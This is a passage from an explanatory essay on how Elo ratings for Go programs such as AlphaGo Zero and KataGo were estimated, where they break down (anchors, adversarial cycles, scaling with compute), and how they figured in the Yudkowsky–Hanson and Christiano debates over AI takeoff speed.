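| Anchor | Anchor's assumed European rating | Replica's Elo lead over it | Replica's estimated goratings rating |
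|---|---|---|---|
| Pachi, 10,000 simulated games per move | 2,200 | 1,868 | 3,813 |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulated games per move | 2,400 at most | 1,230 | 3,419 |
| GnuGo | 1,050 | 2,099 | 3,174 |

The highest estimate places the replica just below the world's top player, then rated 3,845, and the lowest places it about 300th. The two estimates differ by 639 points only because they use different anchors.

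Wang and colleagues also used Lee Sedol as an anchor, linking the replica to him through AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee. This put the replica 31 points above Lee. They advised caution because the calculation depends on transitivity across several versions of AlphaGo and treats a two-hour match against a human as if each side had one second per move.

The spread does not come from program ratings simply being too high. In games between programs, the version of Pachi with more search was 638 points stronger than the version with less. Their assumed human ranks imply a gap of only about 244 points, so the extra search seems to have helped much more against programs than against people. But the weaker Pachi was only 231 points above GnuGo in games between programs, while their human ranks imply a gap of about 870. Some of this mismatch may come from the ranks, which are rough. Either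 way, multiplying the program scale by a constant would not make it agree with the human one.

### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

The main result of Wang and colleagues is a cycle in which their program beats KataGo, KataGo would easily beat amateur Go players, and amateurs beat the program. They trained the program specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

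Based only on its games against KataGo, this program would be rated about 600 Elo points above KataGo, making it the strongest Go player in the world, but its games against amateurs would give it a low rating. If the program, KataGo and an amateur played each other equally often, their best-fitting ratings would be about equal, and Elo would predict an even game in every pairing.

Self-play did little to correct mistakes that KataGo's own earlier versions never exploited, so such cycles could survive at a high level of play. One might have expected them to disappear, because self-play should have exposed KataGo to the weaknesses that are easiest to exploit. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research arguing that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger.

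Games between related programs can fail to reveal even a drastic change in vulnerability. An earlier attacking program had won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then changed one rule in KataGo's play, and the same attacker lost all 1,600 of its games. Without search, the changed KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the original, which puts the original only about 30 Elo points ahead.

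KataGo was still vulnerable after the change. Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the changed version, and this is the program that beat it even with search. KataGo's developers later trained it on games in which the attack was used, but the underlying weakness remained. The attack also worked against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training, and human experts learned to use it. Programs trained in similar ways can therefore share a weakness that games between them are unlikely to reveal.

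An Elo rating describes average results against a particular group of opponents, whereas the attackers looked for KataGo's worst case and could consult its network while choosing their moves. Their results therefore do not mean that KataGo's ordinary rating is hundreds of points too high. KataGo is superhuman against professionals who play normal Go, but its rating can't be used to predict how it will do against an opponent that plays very differently from the opponents in that group.

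### Comparing ratings from different papers

Researchers still use DeepMind's ratings as a general scale. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program called QZero for five months on seven GPUs. It settled at 5 dan when playing without search on an online Go platform, which they estimate as an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100. They plot this beside the ratings of AlphaGo's raw network (2,200) and AlphaGo Zero's (3,055), and mention AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 with search. From this they conclude that QZero is comparable to AlphaGo.

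The comparison is hard to interpret because QZero's rating comes from games against people online and an estimated conversion from the platform's ranks, while DeepMind's ratings come mostly from games between programs. Liu and Wang also use the 2025 goratings list to give a range of 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals, although DeepMind had tied its scale to that list in 2015. QZero and AlphaGo's raw network differ by 100 to 200 points, far less than the 639 points by which the choice of anchor changed the AlphaZero replica's rating. QZero's 5-dan rank is more informative because it at least describes how the program did against the people on that platform.

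Ota and colleagues, by contrast, used win rates against a fixed opponent as their main measure and reported Elo ratings only as a supplement. In preliminary experiments, they found that the ratings of unchanged programs could shift considerably when they changed which other programs were in the tournament. They warn that this can happen even with fixed anchors, and that comparing Elo ratings across papers requires identical tournaments. They relied on win rates because they could not reproduce the earlier tournaments, whose full details were not public.

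## How the curves were used in arguments about fast AI progress

The speed of AlphaGo Zero's rise attracted as much attention as its final rating. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis wrote that the program had accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge "during a period of just a few days". They hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Other writers soon used the results as evidence about how quickly, and by how much, AI in general might surpass people.

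### The distance to the best humans

Regan (2017), in *Truth From Zero?*, measured DeepMind's achievements by the programs' lead over the best human players. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 was more than 1,500 points above the best human's. In shogi, he compared AlphaZero's rating of nearly 4,500 with 2,703 for the top human, also a lead of over 1,500. In chess, the lead was under 700. He considered the results in Go and shogi the greater achievements.

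A 1,500-point lead means odds of about 5,600 to one, so no feasible match against a human could confirm it. The shogi figure is even less reliable, because AlphaZero's rating was anchored to the program Elmo, while the 2,703 rating came from a list of human players that may have a different zero point.

Games also differ in how far play can improve beyond the best humans. Regan estimated that perfect play in chess would have a rating of at most 3,500 to 3,600. He reasoned that a slightly randomised version of a top program could score at least 10–15% against any strategy, and a score in that range corresponds to a deficit of about 300 to 380 points. Stockfish was rated 3,226 on the list he trusted most. If he was right, a perfect chess program would lead the best humans by at most about 800 points, so the larger lead in Go is partly due to the game itself.

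Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) uses this ceiling on chess Elo ratings to estimate how long progress could continue at its past pace. The best chess programs had been gaining about 50 points a year. With AlphaZero near 3,500 and perfect play near 3,600, that could continue for only about two more years. The post also considers an exponentiated form of Elo. On that scale, a gain of 50 points a year becomes growth of about a third every year, so the straight line on an Elo graph becomes an accelerating curve.

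### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The best-known argument based on AlphaGo Zero was about "foom", a very rapid rise of one AI system to overwhelming power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people adding technologies over decades.

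In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he recalled it, Hanson had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised components from many companies, which would stop any single laboratory from getting far ahead. But one company had built AlphaGo Zero, and it played better than its predecessor with a simpler design and without centuries of human Go knowledge. In two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to playing far better than all of them, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general AI, but he argued that progress in Go should have looked different if AI progress had to be slow and specific to each field.

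Yudkowsky's argument does not use Elo at all. It would survive even if every rating above Lee Sedol's were several hundred points too high.

Hanson replied that the real question was how fast one system could improve relative to the rest of the world, across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat humans at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting regression lines. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and doubted that it was the last one AI would need. Most software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, so he thought a program built mainly around one of them was weak evidence about broad systems. He had argued in 2016 on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a small, secretive team sometimes makes one big advance, but that most economic value comes from many small ones.

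One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero was more than an extra tool because it replaced a complicated combination of tools with something simpler. The objection is fair, but a result in one game can't establish a trend towards simplicity.

Later developments fit neither man's account completely. Hanson had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. By 2025 a single language model could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents (Silver and Sutton, 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*), which counts heavily against Hanson's estimate. But language models got this breadth by training on huge amounts of human writing, whereas Yudkowsky had emphasised that AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge.

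### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo again in a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress. Christiano tried to work out how far ahead of schedule DeepMind had been.

Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and he estimated that DeepMind's best program was seven to ten stones ahead of that trend. He attributed about three of those stones to extra computing power. Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone looking back could always choose a different one to make events seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

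He then redid the calculation in Elo. DeepMind's best program was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. (He called it AlphaZero, but the figure he used is AlphaGo Zero's.) At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, which put progress 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. Faster hardware during play accounted for at least two of those years, and he also allowed for self-play inflating the ratings. His final guess was about ten years, up from five at the start of the discussion.

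Much of that lead comes from the least reliable part of the scale. Lee Sedol's rating of about 3,515 was roughly 1,590 points above Crazy Stone's. At 200 points a year from 2012, programs would have reached his level around 2020, so AlphaGo was about four years early. The other seven years of the 11-year lead come from ratings above Lee's, which depend almost entirely on games between DeepMind's own programs. Every 200 points of inflation in those ratings would shorten the lead by a year. Yudkowsky wondered whether Elo still measured the same thing in this range, and Christiano called it extremely problematic.

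The lead also depends on hardware. With one GPU, single-machine AlphaGo was rated 2,181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone, or little more than a year of progress at Christiano's pace. With eight GPUs it was rated 2,890, a lead of nearly five years at the same pace. DeepMind may have used different time limits for these ratings, so the comparison is rough.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more about the cause of the jump than about its size. Christiano thought it happened because a large laboratory took over from individual programmers in a field where few people had spent much money. He expected far more investment in any AI capable of transforming the economy, which would leave less room for one team to leap ahead. Yudkowsky thought important advances often come from areas where few people are investing, and saw no reason for general AI to be an exception.

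AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress, also measures jumps in years of earlier progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and only one notable jump, of four years, in 2008. AlphaZero could not have appeared on the public list used for that result, because DeepMind never released it. Christiano's ten years for Go would be large by the standards of chess but small compared with the biggest jumps in other technologies.

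At least one prediction of when programs would beat the best humans was close. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and expected superhuman Go in four years, which was only a year too early. Progress then slowed, so he would probably have changed his forecast if he had repeated it about a year before AlphaGo's victory. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten accepted that AlphaGo's Elo would have looked continuous from inside DeepMind, but argued that some measure over some period will always give a straight line.

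### Research time and training time

DeepMind's graphs show the hours in one training run of a finished method and leave out the years people spent developing it. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, looked at research time instead. Go programs were better than human beginners by 1987 and reached the top human level in 2017, so crossing the human range took more than 30 years.

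The 2017 date does not depend on an accurate rating for AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie in a three-game match in May, and by October AlphaGo Zero had won 89 of 100 games against that version. Grace reasoned that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, AlphaGo Zero would have won more than half of its games against him. The argument still assumes that rating gaps add up, but it leaves a very large margin for error.

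How quickly AI crossed the human range depends on where one starts counting.

| Start | End | Kind of time | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than beginners, by 1987 | Best humans, 2017 | Research | More than 30 years |
| Strong amateurs (4–5 dan), 2012 | Win over Lee Sedol, 2016 | Research | 4 years |
| Win over Fan Hui, October 2015 | Win over Lee Sedol, March 2016 | Research | 5 months |
| Random play | AlphaGo Lee's level | One AlphaGo Zero training run | 36 hours |

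The last row is easy to misread. The four TPUs are what the finished AlphaGo Zero used to play, and training took far more hardware. Yudkowsky mentions the four TPUs and the three days of self-play in the same sentence. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, likewise contrasts AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours of training with AlphaGo Lee's several months, and then four TPUs with 48.

### Elo against compute

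Plotting Elo against compute, the total calculation used in training, removes the effect of how many chips ran in parallel. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did this for Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 models with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and had 2,800 saved versions play about 700 million games. The program MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure each model's distance from it without using human ratings as a reference.

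Between random and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Individual runs followed an S-shape, with little progress at first, then a climb and a plateau. Jones had wondered whether ratings would spike when a model discovered some key insight, but he found no spikes. He cautioned that this might be peculiar to Hex. The distance from random to perfect play also grew by 500 points with each increase in board size, so a bigger board widens the range of ratings even if the method stays the same.

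If Elo rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the same curve plotted against hours of training rises steeply and then flattens. On fixed hardware, going from one hour of training to ten adds about as much Elo as going from ten hours to 100. Steady returns to compute would therefore produce a dramatic early climb once a program has started to improve.

We can't simply apply the Hex figure to Go. AlphaZero played nearly 29 times as many training games as the three-day AlphaGo Zero. If the number of games is a rough measure of compute, the Hex rate implies a gain of about 730 Elo points. AlphaZero won 61% of the games in their match, which corresponds to a lead of 78 points. The lead may have been smaller because both programs were near the plateau for networks of their size.

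Neumann and Gros (2022) give some support to this explanation in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on the simpler games Connect Four and Pentago, and found that Elo grew with the logarithm of network size until play was almost perfect. They also estimated the best network size for each amount of compute. By that estimate, DeepMind's networks were far too small for the compute used to train them, but this extrapolates from very small networks and much easier games.

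Neumann and Gros also show what a straight line on such a graph means. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength $\gamma$:

$$r = 400 \log_{10} \gamma, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

If the rating rises by $c$ points each time a resource $X$ grows tenfold, strength is proportional to $X^{c/400}$. For compute, the exponent was 0.55 in both games, so a program with twice its opponent's compute should win about 59% of the time. The researchers calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's Hex data, which implies a 71% win rate, and could not explain the difference. For network size, the exponent was about 0.88.

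The straight lines are not just a product of the Elo formula. In *Size Scaling in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Neumann and Gros also used a rating method that does not assume the formula, and still found nearly straight lines, with slight flattening for the largest networks. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), researchers can use these regularities to plan how much compute they will need to reach a desired rating.

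Equal steps in Elo are equal ratios of odds, but not necessarily equal amounts of skill, as Wu's example of five Go players showed. Jones gives a toy example, which he credits to Christiano, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. A player with ten times as many draws as its opponent always has ten-to-one odds of winning, a lead of 400 Elo points. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, the best of ten draws averages 0.909, the best of 100 averages 0.990, and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999. Both tenfold increases add 400 points, but the first raises the average best draw by 0.081 and the second by only 0.009.

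*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language-model agents in programming contests. Many independent attempts are enough to produce a straight line when Elo is plotted against the logarithm of compute. At larger budgets, the agents' ratings followed such a line or flattened, while human contestants gained more from each doubling of time. A straight line alone therefore does not show that a system is building on what it has learned. AlphaZero clearly did build on it, since its training games changed the network.

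### From Go to open-ended problems

A computer can apply the rules of Go exactly and determine who won, so a program can learn from millions of games without a human judge. In 2025, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, credited AlphaZero with "impressive and potentially unlimited scalability" in network size, experience and thinking time. They also acknowledged that such programs did not progress from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems in the real world.

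In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect the next generation of AI to combine AlphaZero's ability to discover its own strategies with the breadth of language models. Its rewards would come from measurable results such as exam scores, heart rates or carbon dioxide levels. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs and generated 100 million more using a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

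AlphaProof shows that the approach works beyond board games, but formal mathematics shares Go's main advantage, which is that a computer can check the result. Many of the other proposed rewards take much longer to measure. AlphaGo Zero played more than a million games a day, while it might take months to see whether one fitness plan from a health assistant had worked.

Forecasters use "takeoff" for the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days. It describes an argument for rapid takeoff in which AI automates much of AI research, compressing years of progress into months or weeks. Christiano granted in 2021 that progress would be extremely fast if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at its games. How much DeepMind's curves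 support the argument for rapid takeoff depends on whether an AI could test a research idea almost as reliably, and with almost as few resources, as AlphaZero could play a game and determine the winner.
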